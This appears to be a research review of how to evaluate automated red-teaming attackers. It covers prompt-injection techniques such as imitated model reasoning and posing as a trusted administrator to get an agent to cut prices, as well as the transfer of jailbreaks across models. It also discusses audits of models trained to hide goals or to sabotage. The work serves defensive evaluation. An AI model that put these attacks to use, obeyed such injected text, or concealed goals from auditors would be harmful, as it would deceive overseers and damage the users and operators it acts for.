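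Training data is the hardest reference set to check. An attacker built on a commercial language model was probably trained on many published attacks, and outsiders can't search its training data. They can, however, remove any list of known attacks it is given. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) removed such a list at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Their attacker is a group of 16 agents that share notes and start from a database of strategies that worked before. After each success, the program compares the winning attack with every stored strategy, and a language model writes a new entry only if none matches. The database therefore serves as a reference set, although the paper's main text doesn't report how accurate the matching is.

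The target in this experiment was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the attacker had 150 queries per scenario.

| Model running the attack | Prepared database | Empty database | Empty at first, updated during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 9% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% | 65% | 95% |

The weaker model depended heavily on known strategies, while the stronger one did almost as well without them. The stronger model's attacks weren't necessarily new, since it may have learned similar ones in training. The last column shows how much an attacker can raise its success rate by reusing its own finds, without needing a new idea each time.

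### A procedure for checking novelty

The evaluator should freeze the reference set before the attacker starts, and record its date and sources. Otherwise someone can see the results and then leave out an earlier attack that would make a find look less new.

For each success, the evaluator then removes the wording of the goal and looks up the most similar attacks in the set. Dziemian's team used embeddings in a related way, linking successful attacks whose cosine similarity was above 0.8. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Searching by embedding easily finds reused templates like this one, but it can miss a known technique that has been reworded. A second search by technique label helps with those cases.

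Next, readers compare each find with its neighbours and decide whether it works in a new way or only has new wording. They shouldn't know which text came from the attacker. The evaluator can measure their error rate by mixing in reworded known attacks. Suppose readers call 15 of 100 finds new, but also call 4 of the 50 reworded attacks new. Their error rate on old attacks is 8%, so about half of the 15 may not be new.

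Finally, the evaluator adapts the nearest known attack to the same goal and tries it on the same target the same number of times. If the new message gets the shop's password in 40 of 100 tries and the known attack gets it in 38, the new message adds little in practice. If the known attack works only twice, the new message exposes a weakness that a test with known attacks would probably have missed, even if readers consider it a rewording of the known attack.

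Readers may also be wrong about what makes an attack work. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied a class of attack in which text from outside imitates the target's reasoning. When they had a language model rephrase the imitations to keep the argument but no longer sound like the target, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing plausible arguments with absurd ones made little difference (63% against 60%). These attacks therefore work because of their style, and the argument matters little. A reader might mistake a new argument in the same style for a new attack.

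### Rewarding an attacker for new techniques

Developers can also make novelty part of the attacker's reward, as Google does for Gemini 4, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Rewarding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings is a sensible aim, because attackers can easily earn diversity rewards by rewording their attacks.

A judge has to distinguish new techniques from new wordings thousands of times during training, and the language model that Wen and colleagues used for a similar rating was easily fooled. The reward also depends on the reference set, because it is much easier for a red-teamer to differ from its own earlier finds than from everything that Google has catalogued.

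To verify such a reward, outsiders would need the reference set, the rule for distinguishing techniques from wordings, and a sample of the attacks that earned the reward. Developers rarely release even the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues report that most teams with adaptive attackers share neither code nor models, because criminals could use them.

### GPT-Red's claim to a new class of attack

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI credits an early version with finding "a novel class" of prompt injection, in which the attack imitates the target's own reasoning. Ye's team studied the same class. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and after further training it succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote to their paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the attack as "independently novel" at the time of discovery and acknowledge that Ye's team also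 found it.

Neither statement gives a date for the discovery, so a checker has to reconstruct the order of events from other records.

- **February 2025.** Martin Kuo and colleagues published a related attack, which the reference list of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) dates to that month. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), which has entries from later years, it alters a model's reasoning and puts it back into the request. Refusals fell from 98% to below 2%.
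- **August 2025.** OpenAI ran a public red-teaming contest on two of its open models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, reports that it offered $500,000 in prizes for "novel" vulnerabilities. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) puts the turnout at more than 5,900 people and 600 entries. One entry, by Ye and Cui, used invented reasoning about invented rules. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, describes their presentation at the closing symposium, where an OpenAI researcher was the host.
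- **Late 2025.** Contestants in the IPI Arena used imitation reasoning in nearly 14,000 entries. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian's team distinguished, at 4.3%. A language model assigned the labels, so the count is approximate.
- **March 2026.** Ye and colleagues published their paper.
- **July 2026.** OpenAI announced GPT-Red, and wrote that it had trained the earlier versions "over the last six months".

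If that phrase covers the version that made the discovery, GPT-Red found this class of attack around the start of 2026, several months after people had demonstrated it in OpenAI's own contest. On the public evidence, this looks more like a rediscovery than a first discovery. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a dated training record.

The rediscovery could still be independent. Wallace's team saw simple attacks early in training and imitation reasoning only later, which suggests the attacker found that technique by trial and error. But the underlying language model's earlier training data may have included the idea, and red-team training may only have reinforced it. Sampling many attacks from the model before red-team training would show whether it already used the technique.

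The date of the class also depends on how broadly one defines it. Kuo's attack altered reasoning that the target had produced, while Ye's team had another model invent the reasoning. The class dates to February 2025 if we treat these as one mechanism, and to August if we separate them.

Imitation reasoning succeeded more often than known attacks. Ye and colleagues tested it on six OpenAI models, where plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. It succeeded on 17% to 52% of requests with the three GPT-5 models and more than 80% with the other three. The figures for standard jailbreaks came from OpenAI's reports, so the conditions may have differed. A second test avoided this problem by running both kinds of attack on the same agents. An ordinary prompt injection got the agent to upload a secret file in 0% to 2% of runs on every model but one, where the rate was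 26%. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

### GPT-Red against human contestants

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people, using its own copy of the IPI Arena scenarios and GPT-5.1 as the target. The announcement reports success on 84% of scenarios for GPT-Red and 13% for humans. The two sides worked under different conditions:

| | Contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
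| Number | 464 people, with 130 to 160 on most targets | One trained model |
| Information | The conversation so far, the exact action to trigger, and the agent's responses | Usually the last user message, the text it may alter and the agent's responses, sometimes with word probabilities |
| Effort | 271,588 tries on 13 targets in about three weeks | "A limited number of queries" for practice, then one final attack |

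In most scenarios, contestants also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply to the user. A comparison is fair only if the automated red-teamer has to follow the same rule.

The 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues call the measure "average ASR". It can't be the share of scenarios that the contestants broke between them, because they broke 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) on Claude Opus 4.5, their hardest target, and at least that share on every other target, including GPT-5.1. OpenAI's copy of GPT-5.1 may have been harder to break, because the contest ran the model with its reasoning switched off, but that is a less likely explanation for the 13%.

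An average of this kind is a poor measure of what a group can do. If ten people each wrote an attack with an independent 13% chance of success, at least one attack would work in 75% of scenarios (1 − 0.87^10). The untrained GPT-5.5 also roughly matched the human figure with a single attack and no practice queries, which suggests that 13% describes a typical attack rather than the best people can do.

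The comparison does show that one program can produce working attacks for most of a set of scenarios without recruiting hundreds of people. Its attacks also stay current. GPT-5.6 resisted every stored human attack from the contest, apart from one grading error, while GPT-Red still succeeded just under 4% of the time. However, nobody asked people to write new attacks for GPT-5.6 in that test.

The same gap affects the argument that human red-teaming is nearly at the end of its usefulness. Kurakin's team bases this argument partly on stored contest attacks, which succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. Their own attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320. But it wrote new attacks for that model, and its goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. Such actions show fewer signs of an attack than the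 harmful ones in the contest.

### Two comparisons with different winners

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with automated methods and also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The contestants succeeded in every scenario in the contest, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. The paper calls human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence.

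The size of the group explains some of this, since if 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The automated attacks had advantages too, including large amounts of computing power and, for some methods, access to the target's internals. The rules also required people to get the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's.

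Nasr and colleagues report automated and human results in different units. Their automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each of two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. For people, they report 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, which can't be converted to rates without the number of attempts. They chose whichever attack seemed most likely to break each defence and didn't intend to rank people against programs, so the results are good evidence against the defences but not a controlled comparison of attackers.

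*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla et al., 2025) compared automated and manual sessions on the same set of hacking challenges. Automated sessions had a higher success rate on most challenges, especially those that reward systematic exploration or pattern matching. Manual sessions sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning or an unusual approach. Users chose whether to automate, and more skilled users may have done so more often, which could explain part of the advantage. People also wrote or ran the programs used in the automated sessions, so the successes of those sessions partly reflect human ideas.

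### Testing originality directly

The organisers of all these tests fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so attackers scored well for breaking a given scenario quickly or often but got no credit for noticing a danger that the organisers had overlooked. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own result, noting that people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red".

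Attackers can achieve high success rates without new ideas. For one group of defences that included Spotlighting, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it. One successful attack used what they call a common technique, presenting the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. A year later, Kurakin's team listed a very similar skill among the advantages of their strongest attacker. That attacker seems to have been better at carrying out a known idea. The team also found that it settled on promising strategies faster and was better at avoiding suspicious wording.

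Originality is very unevenly spread among human red-teamers. Dziemian's team identified five templates that worked across several scenarios and models with minimal changes, and four of the five each came from a single contestant. An average over all 464 contestants hides those four templates, although a developer would learn more from them than from thousands of ordinary attempts.

In a direct test, people and the program would have the same target, information and budget, and would choose their own scenarios. The evaluator would then mix the successful attacks, hide who made them, and have readers group them by mechanism. Suppose people produce 300 successful attacks that use 12 mechanisms, and the program produces 3,000 that use 15, with nine mechanisms common to both. Six mechanisms are then unique to the program and three to people. If random samples of 300 of the program's successes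 contain only 10 mechanisms on average, the program found more mechanisms than people because it produced more attacks. The evaluator would also have to check all nine unshared mechanisms against the frozen reference set, because an attack that only one side found may have been known for years.

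## Testing on targets the attacker has not seen

Evaluators can apply all the measures described so far to a single target. An attacker that does well on them may still depend on that target's quirks, and developers usually want an attacker that will also work on their next model. To find out whether it will, they have to test it on held-out targets.

### Attack transfer and attacker transfer

Replaying old attacks on a new target (attack transfer) can give very different results from letting the attacker start afresh on it (attacker transfer). Suppose an attacker probes one shop's chatbot, notices which pretexts it partly accepts, and builds a message around them. That message may fail on every other shop's chatbot, but the attacker can repeat the process on each of them and write one that works.

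The threat model determines which kind of transfer matters more. A criminal who can't practise on the target has to rely on attack transfer. A developer testing its own model can let the attacker practise on it, so attacker transfer is usually the more useful measure.

To measure attack transfer, the evaluator collects the successful attacks on each target and replays them on all the targets. The table entry for attacks found on target *i* and replayed on target *j* is

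*T*ᵢⱼ = (number of these attacks that succeed on *j*) / (number found on *i*)

Here is an invented example with three shops' chatbots, 100 attacks found on each, and one replay of each attack per chatbot:

| | Replayed on A | Replayed on B | Replayed on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found on A | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Attacks found on B | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| Attacks found on C | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Plain request | 0% | 0% | 40% |

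The diagonal (80%, 70%, 90%) gives the success rate when the evaluator replays attacks on the chatbot where the attacker found them. These rates are below 100% because the chatbot's replies vary and the search keeps lucky successes along with reliable ones. An evaluator who assumed 100% without replaying the attacks would exaggerate every loss. For example, attacks found on A would appear to lose 90 percentage points on B, when they actually lose 70.

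Each column compares attacks on the same chatbot. On A, attacks found on A succeed 80% of the time and attacks imported from other chatbots succeed 10% of the time on average, so tailoring attacks to A adds about 70 percentage points. On C, imported attacks succeed 45% to 50% of the time, but that is only 5 to 10 points more than the plain request, which works 40% of the time.

If the same attacker starts afresh on each chatbot and gets the password in 75%, 70% and 95% of tests, it is good at attacking all three, even though its attacks on one seldom work on the others. An attacker's attacks can also work on all three chatbots even if it can't adapt to a new one. For example, an attacker that always poses as the store manager might score 80% in every cell, because all three chatbots trust managers. But if a fourth chatbot didn't trust managers, the attacker's old attacks would fail, and so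 would any new ones it wrote.

### Early claims about universal suffixes

The best-known claim of attack transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG. Andy Zou and colleagues searched for attack strings on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and 13B, and then tried them on commercial models. The strings succeeded on 87.9% of requests with GPT-3.5, 66% with PaLM 2, 53.6% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Many readers concluded that a string found on one model would generally work on others.

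Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether attack strings transfer to new models, using 13 open models. They used the same combinations of source models as Zou's team and ran the search for strings three times for each. They measured how much a string raised the attack success rate over the plain request, counting any drop as zero. To judge success, they used a classifier, Llama Guard, instead of checking for refusal phrases. Some strings worked on a few new models, such as MPT 7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average gain was zero.

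Strings also transferred poorly between similar models. Those found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. But strings found on Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that same model by only 4 percentage points, or one goal out of 25, so there was hardly a working attack to transfer.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They think their results contradict only the broader claim that such strings transfer reliably, not the 2023 experiments. Vicuna's training may explain part of the difference. It learned from the replies of a larger aligned model, so it may share weaknesses with company models but not with Llama 2. Evaluators should treat a model trained on another model's replies as related to that model, even if a different organisation released it.

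The strings transferred more easily to new goals than to new targets. On models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, most of the strings also worked for harmful requests from five other collections. An attack can therefore work for many goals and still be specific to one model.

### Training against one target or several

A trained attacker has more opportunity than a single string to adapt to its target, for better or worse. OpenAI's GPT-Red study gives the most detailed account of how the choice of training targets affects this. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and a group of target models, called defenders, at the same time. Each round went as follows:

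1. The training program picked a defender and an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code.
2. It chose a place where outside text enters the task and gave the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a key.
3. The attacker tried drafts on the defender, read the results and submitted one final attack.
4. The program checked that the attack obeyed the threat model, then inserted it and let the defender continue.
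5. The attacker earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender if it resisted and finished its task. Reinforcement learning then updated both.

As the defenders learned to resist one approach, the attacker had to find another. To check whether the attacker was forgetting earlier skills, Wallace and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at several stages of one run and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones. An attacker that had adapted only to its latest opponent would probably have done worse against the others.

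Two simpler arrangements gave worse results. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. When only the attacker was learning, it improved mainly against the defender it trained on, did worse on held-out defenders, and was more prone to mode collapse. The paper gives no figures for these findings, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

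Wallace and colleagues then trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders that were not learning. They replayed the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, and the researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to examine each defender and tailor its attack. This is a reasonable interpretation, since the attacker could practise on a defender before writing its final attack. The evidence would be stronger with a control in which the attacker gets no practice. If practice didn't raise the success rate, the failed replays would more likely be due to chance or fragile attacks than to tailoring.

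The nine defenders were frozen, so a variety of targets may be enough to produce tailored attacks even when the targets don't learn. Other studies also provide evidence for using varied targets. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes TRACE, an attacker that holds multi-turn conversations. After training on the open model gpt-oss-20b alone, it averaged 80% on familiar model families and 72% on unfamiliar ones. After training on two families, it averaged 86% on those and 90% on Qwen models, which it had never attacked. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of mixed training, because Llama models, on which the gpt-oss attacker did relatively badly, were unfamiliar only to that attacker.

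Kwon and colleagues trained an attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it produced only three distinct attacks. By contrast, they found that another attacker, Jailbreak-R1, did well on several unseen targets, which they attributed to its training on a range of models.

But an attacker trained on one target can still succeed against others. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) presents the attacker of the same name from the AutoPI comparison, a model with only 4 billion parameters. After training against GPT-5.6-Terra, it had some success against all six new targets tested, and beat a static baseline on the first attempt against each. Against Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD, also new to it, it succeeded in 49.0% of AgentDyn's scenarios on the first attempt and 87.1% within ten. These results are better than the warning about poor transfer in *Agent Against Agent* would suggest. Training against a strong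 target may help, because tricks that work only on weak models won't beat it.

### What the main studies held out

A paper can call a test "unseen" when only the target is new and the goals and judge are the same as in training, or when only the goals are new.

| Study | New in the test | Familiar from development | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Scenarios, attack software and a deployed agent | The target's developer, OpenAI, for most tests | The target's actions |
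| AgenticRed | Company models and some of the goals | The judge | HarmBench's classifier, also used in the search |
| REPRO | Nothing set aside in advance | The goals, the judge and finds from earlier targets | Qwen3-8B, which also ended the search |
| General-purpose attacker | Goals and the checks for them | The targets | Detectors from garak |

GPT-Red was tested under the widest range of new conditions. In the IPI Arena test, where OpenAI also compared it with people, the scenarios differed from those in training. The target was GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had trained GPT-Red against past models up to GPT-5.5, so the test is better evidence of how GPT-Red performs in new scenarios than of how it performs against new targets.

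A second test changed the harness, the software that connects the attacker with its tools and target. GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training. It could move between tasks and apply lessons from one to another. Wallace and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 in the same harness, with three independent runs for each attacker. Both did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red kept succeeding on harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so this comparison isolates what the red-team training added. With only ten tasks, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

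The most realistic test was an attack on a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent built by Andon Labs ran the machine, answering customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its objectives: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. In the price attack, it posed as a trusted administrator.

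The vending machine test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a deployed system. But the test covered only one agent, and the paper describes no other attacker that tried the same objectives. Posing as an administrator is a well-known trick, so an untrained model might have succeeded too.

None of these tests establishes how GPT-Red would do against another company's models. OpenAI replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks on held-out GPT versions, and they worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. This shows transfer only within one model family, and to weaker members of it. GPT-5.6 came later, but OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, so it isn't a neutral test of the attacker. Outsiders can't test GPT-Red on other companies' models themselves, because GPT-Red, its training data and many of its settings are not public.

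AgenticRed made a larger jump between targets. Yuan and colleagues developed its attack programs on small open models and then ran them on company models without retuning. The programs could still query each new target and revise their attacks, so this is attacker transfer. They used HarmBench goals from outside the set that had guided development. The two best programs, developed on different models, compare as follows:

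| Target | Developed on Qwen3-8B: success rate | Queries per success | Developed on Llama 2 7B: success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70% | 52 | 100% | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 85 | 88% | 221 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 54% | 55 | 60% | 957 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 53 | 48% | 736 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 33 | 100% | 45 |
| Average of seven company models | 70% | 49 | 85% | 324 |

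The choice of development target seems to matter a great deal. Llama 2 7B is old and limited but unusually hard to jailbreak, so the program developed on it had to become more persistent. Qwen3-8B was so easy to jailbreak that the search reached 100% within two generations, after which there was little pressure to find anything stronger. The programs also used different attacker models, Mixtral and Qwen3-8B, so the development target alone can't explain the difference between them. A developer who could make only 50 queries per goal might prefer the program with the lower success rate.

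HarmBench's classifier was used to select the programs during development, and the programs could also query it while attacking the new models, so they could exploit its errors on every target. The StrongREJECT scores are for the open models, so they don't establish how many of the successes on GPT-5.1 were real.

Alotaibi and Ahmed reran the whole search on each of REPRO's 36 targets and set none aside while building the system. The results therefore show how widely the method can be used, but they don't test transfer and can't reveal overfitting to a particular model.

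REPRO also carries over what it learns from earlier goals. Its strategy library grew from 37 to 58, and up to 8 of the 24 starting prompts for a new goal can come from attacks that worked on earlier ones. Targets late in the sequence therefore faced a better-prepared attacker. Of the 211 searches with saved query logs, more than half went no further than the starting prompts. Some of those successes may be attack transfer, but the paper doesn't separate them. In a smaller test without the saved attacks and learned strategy weights, REPRO still achieved all 50 goals on GPT-4o-mini and 49 of 50 on Llama 3.3 70B, so it doesn't need them on every target.

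REPRO's goals weren't held out either. For each of three targets, Alotaibi and Ahmed searched for a single attack that worked on all 50 goals in a benchmark, and found one. They tested each attack on the same 50 goals, and they call the result coverage, not transfer.

Padmakumar and colleagues come closest to a clean test on new goals with their general-purpose attacker, a version of Qwen3-8B that works from a written description of each goal. The table compares the attacker that did best in validation with the same model before training.

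| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training | 33.9% | 85.0% | 51.1 points |
| New goals | 20.9% | 29.4% | 8.5 points |

Only about a sixth of the gain carried over. The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because different judges scored them. On some new goals, both attackers scored zero because the program that prepared their instructions had changed the goal, so they attempted something garak's detector didn't check for.

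Other results also suggest some overfitting. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the training data, while success on some new goals peaked earlier. Another version of the attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 37.8% of the new goals, compared with 29.4% for the version that did best in validation. Selecting an attacker by its success on familiar goals therefore led to the wrong choice for new goals. The targets in these tests, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, were also used in validation, so the study provides little evidence about new models.

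### When the target is more capable than the attacker

An attacker may succeed less often on a new model because that model is too capable for it, even if the attacker has not overfit to earlier targets. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this effect across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They ran PAIR, TAP and two other prompted methods on 50 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 tries per goal. A judge that was not used in the search decided which attacks succeeded.

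Language models often refuse to write attacks, so some attackers would have looked weak only because they refused. To prevent this, the researchers first trained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro score. Success fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, about 62%, and quickly once it was higher. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability would suggest.

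To predict the success rate, Panfilov and colleagues convert percentages to log odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit a straight line for each target:

logit(ASR) = *a* + *b* × gap

The gap is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the target's, both in log odds, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 for two targets and the attacker scores 62%, a target that scores 50% gives a gap of 0.49 and a predicted success rate of 73%. A target that scores 85% gives a gap of −1.25 and a predicted rate of 8%. The attacker's success rate would be about nine tenths lower on the second target even with no overfitting.

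Weak models are therefore a poor guide to an attacker's performance on strong ones. When every attacker achieves nearly every goal on a small model, the test can't separate good attackers from mediocre ones. If a developer keeps the same attacker for several generations of models, its success rate will tend to fall as the targets become more capable, which is easy to mistake for better safety training. Running an up-to-date attacker alongside the old one helps to tell these explanations apart. If the new attacker succeeds as often on this year's model as the old one did on last year's, the target has probably gained little against attackers of its own generation.

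MMLU-Pro is only a rough stand-in for the ability to attack or resist. Companies with more capable models may also put more effort into safety training, and the researchers did not measure that effort directly. The curve also applies only to prompted attackers with a limited number of tries. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, an attack program using Mixtral, a far weaker model than GPT-5.1, achieved all its goals on GPT-5.1, according to its judge. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* is even smaller than Mixtral. Training, a better attack program or many more queries can make up for some of the gap in capability.

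### Checking for overfitting to a target

An evaluator can find out what an attacker depends on by changing one part of the test at a time. Starting from the conditions used in training, the changes would be:

| Held out | What to keep away from the attacker's developers | What a large loss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Every size and version, and any model trained on the family's replies | The attacker exploits habits of that family |
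| Later versions | Models released after the developers froze the attacker | Its techniques are out of date or patched |
| Goals | Whole kinds of misbehaviour, including reworded versions | It learned particular requests |
| Harness | The tools, message formats and hidden instructions around the target | It relies on details of the test software |

A final test should combine all the changes to the target, because an attacker may cope with each one separately but not with all of them together. Later versions of the target model are the most convincing test, since nobody could have tuned the attacker on a model that didn't exist yet. The evaluator has to record when the developers froze the attacker and any library of past attacks it uses. Nobody should use the held-out targets to choose between versions of the attacker.

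If the attacker may practise on the new target, it should get as many practice queries as it had on the old one. The evaluator should then report both attack transfer, which is whether the old attacks work on the new target, and attacker transfer, which is whether the attacker can find new attacks that work. An attacker whose old attacks fail but whose new ones work has learned to adapt. If both fail, the evaluator still has to rule out that the new target is harder for every attacker before concluding that this one transfers poorly.

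For that, the evaluator runs the same attacker without its training. In this invented example, a trained attacker loses 35 points on each of two new families:

| | Training target | New family D | New family E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | 80% | 45% | 45% |
| Untrained attacker | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Gain from training | 40 points | 35 points | 5 points |

On D, the untrained attacker loses almost as much as the trained one, so D is a harder target and training still adds 35 points. On E, the untrained attacker loses nothing, so nearly all of the gain from training was specific to the old target. The trained attacker keeps 35/40 (88%) of its gain on D and 5/40 (13%) on E.

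The untrained attacker must not refuse to attack, because if it refuses half its assignments, a large improvement after training may mainly reflect fewer refusals. Removing refusals first, as Panfilov and colleagues did, makes the comparison fairer. For attackers that don't train a language model, the baseline is the system's performance before any learning. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), for instance, describes a program that learns which combinations of instructions to give an attacker. The researchers trained it with Mistral 7B as the target and ran it unchanged on Llama 3 70B, then did the reverse, and found that its learned choices beat random ones on the new target.

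If the purpose of the test is to choose between attackers, their order on new targets matters more than their exact success rates. Yuan and colleagues reprint results for five older attackers from the OpenRT comparison:

| Attacker | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 90% | 15.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| ActorAttack | 78.5% | 31% | 10% | 70% |
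| PAIR | 41% | 72.5% | 13% | 82.5% |
| X-Teaming | not given | 95.5% | 47.5% | 94% |
| Jailbroken | not given | 29.5% | 0% | 99% |

The three attackers with results on GPT-3.5 Turbo rank in the opposite order on all three newer models. A developer who chose the best of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have picked the worst of the three for GPT-5.1.

Kendall's tau puts a number on such agreement. The evaluator takes every pair of attackers and checks whether both targets put them in the same order:

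τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. GPT-5.1 and Haiku 4.5 rank nine of the ten pairs of attackers in the same order, so τ is 0.8. They disagree only on AutoDAN-Turbo and Jailbroken, which differ by just one point on Haiku and could easily have come out the other way. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 agree on seven pairs, so τ is 0.4, because Jailbroken moves from fourth place on GPT-5.1 to first on DeepSeek R1. The GPT-5.1 ranking would therefore have predicted the Haiku ranking well but the DeepSeek R1 ranking rather poorly.

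The number of model families tested limits how far these results generalise. Ten versions of one company's model may share the same weakness, so testing all ten adds much less evidence than testing ten unrelated models. If an attacker works on all of *n* new families chosen at random, we can say with 95% confidence that it works on at least a fraction 0.05^(1/*n*) of families. That is only 37% for three families and 74% for ten.

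## Estimating which flaws the attacker missed

Success rates and coverage describe what an attacker found. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much the attacker missed. An evaluator can estimate this by planting flaws in a target and checking how many the attacker finds, by tracking how often the attacker still finds something new, or by comparing what different attackers find.

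### Planting known flaws

Suppose an evaluator trains ten flaws into a copy of the shop's chatbot, such as a habit of giving the password to anyone who quotes an invoice number. The attacker, which knows nothing about them, reports 15 flaws, and six of its reports each match a different planted flaw. Recall is the share of planted flaws that the attacker found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct:

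recall = 6/10 = 60%

precision = 6/15 = 40%

An attacker can raise its recall by reporting more guesses, but this usually lowers its precision, so the evaluator needs both numbers. Some of the nine unmatched reports may be correct, because the chatbot probably had flaws before the evaluator added any. If people confirm three of the nine, precision rises to 9/15, or 60%.

The largest collection of this kind is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success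 if any guess was right, so a successful run could have a precision of only 10%.

With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses another model to write many different openings, which the target continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

Tools also changed which behaviours the agent missed. In one version, the agent could read summaries of conversations produced by Petri, another automated auditor. With these summaries, it identified the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified excessive concern for animals in 37, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. Evaluators should therefore report recall for each planted flaw as well as the average.

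Other studies used fewer planted flaws:

| Planted flaw | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden goal in one model | One investigator agent | Found in 13% of runs |
| The same hidden goal | Many such agents, with their findings combined | Found in 42% of runs |
| Ten behaviours | A red-teaming agent holding hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 found |
| Sabotage in three of five models | An auditing agent alone | 1 of 3 found |
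| The same sabotage | The agent and a human auditor | 3 of 3 found |

The first three results are from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) introduced the hidden goal in a game for human researchers, and three of the four teams discovered it. The developers also used this game to improve the investigator agent, so the agent may do worse on other models. The red-teaming agent's 7 out of 10 is a rough figure, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 89%, and a person had to review the many suspicious conversations the agent produced.

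In the sabotage study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. Without the benign versions, an auditor that called every model a saboteur would have had a perfect score. The human auditor's confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

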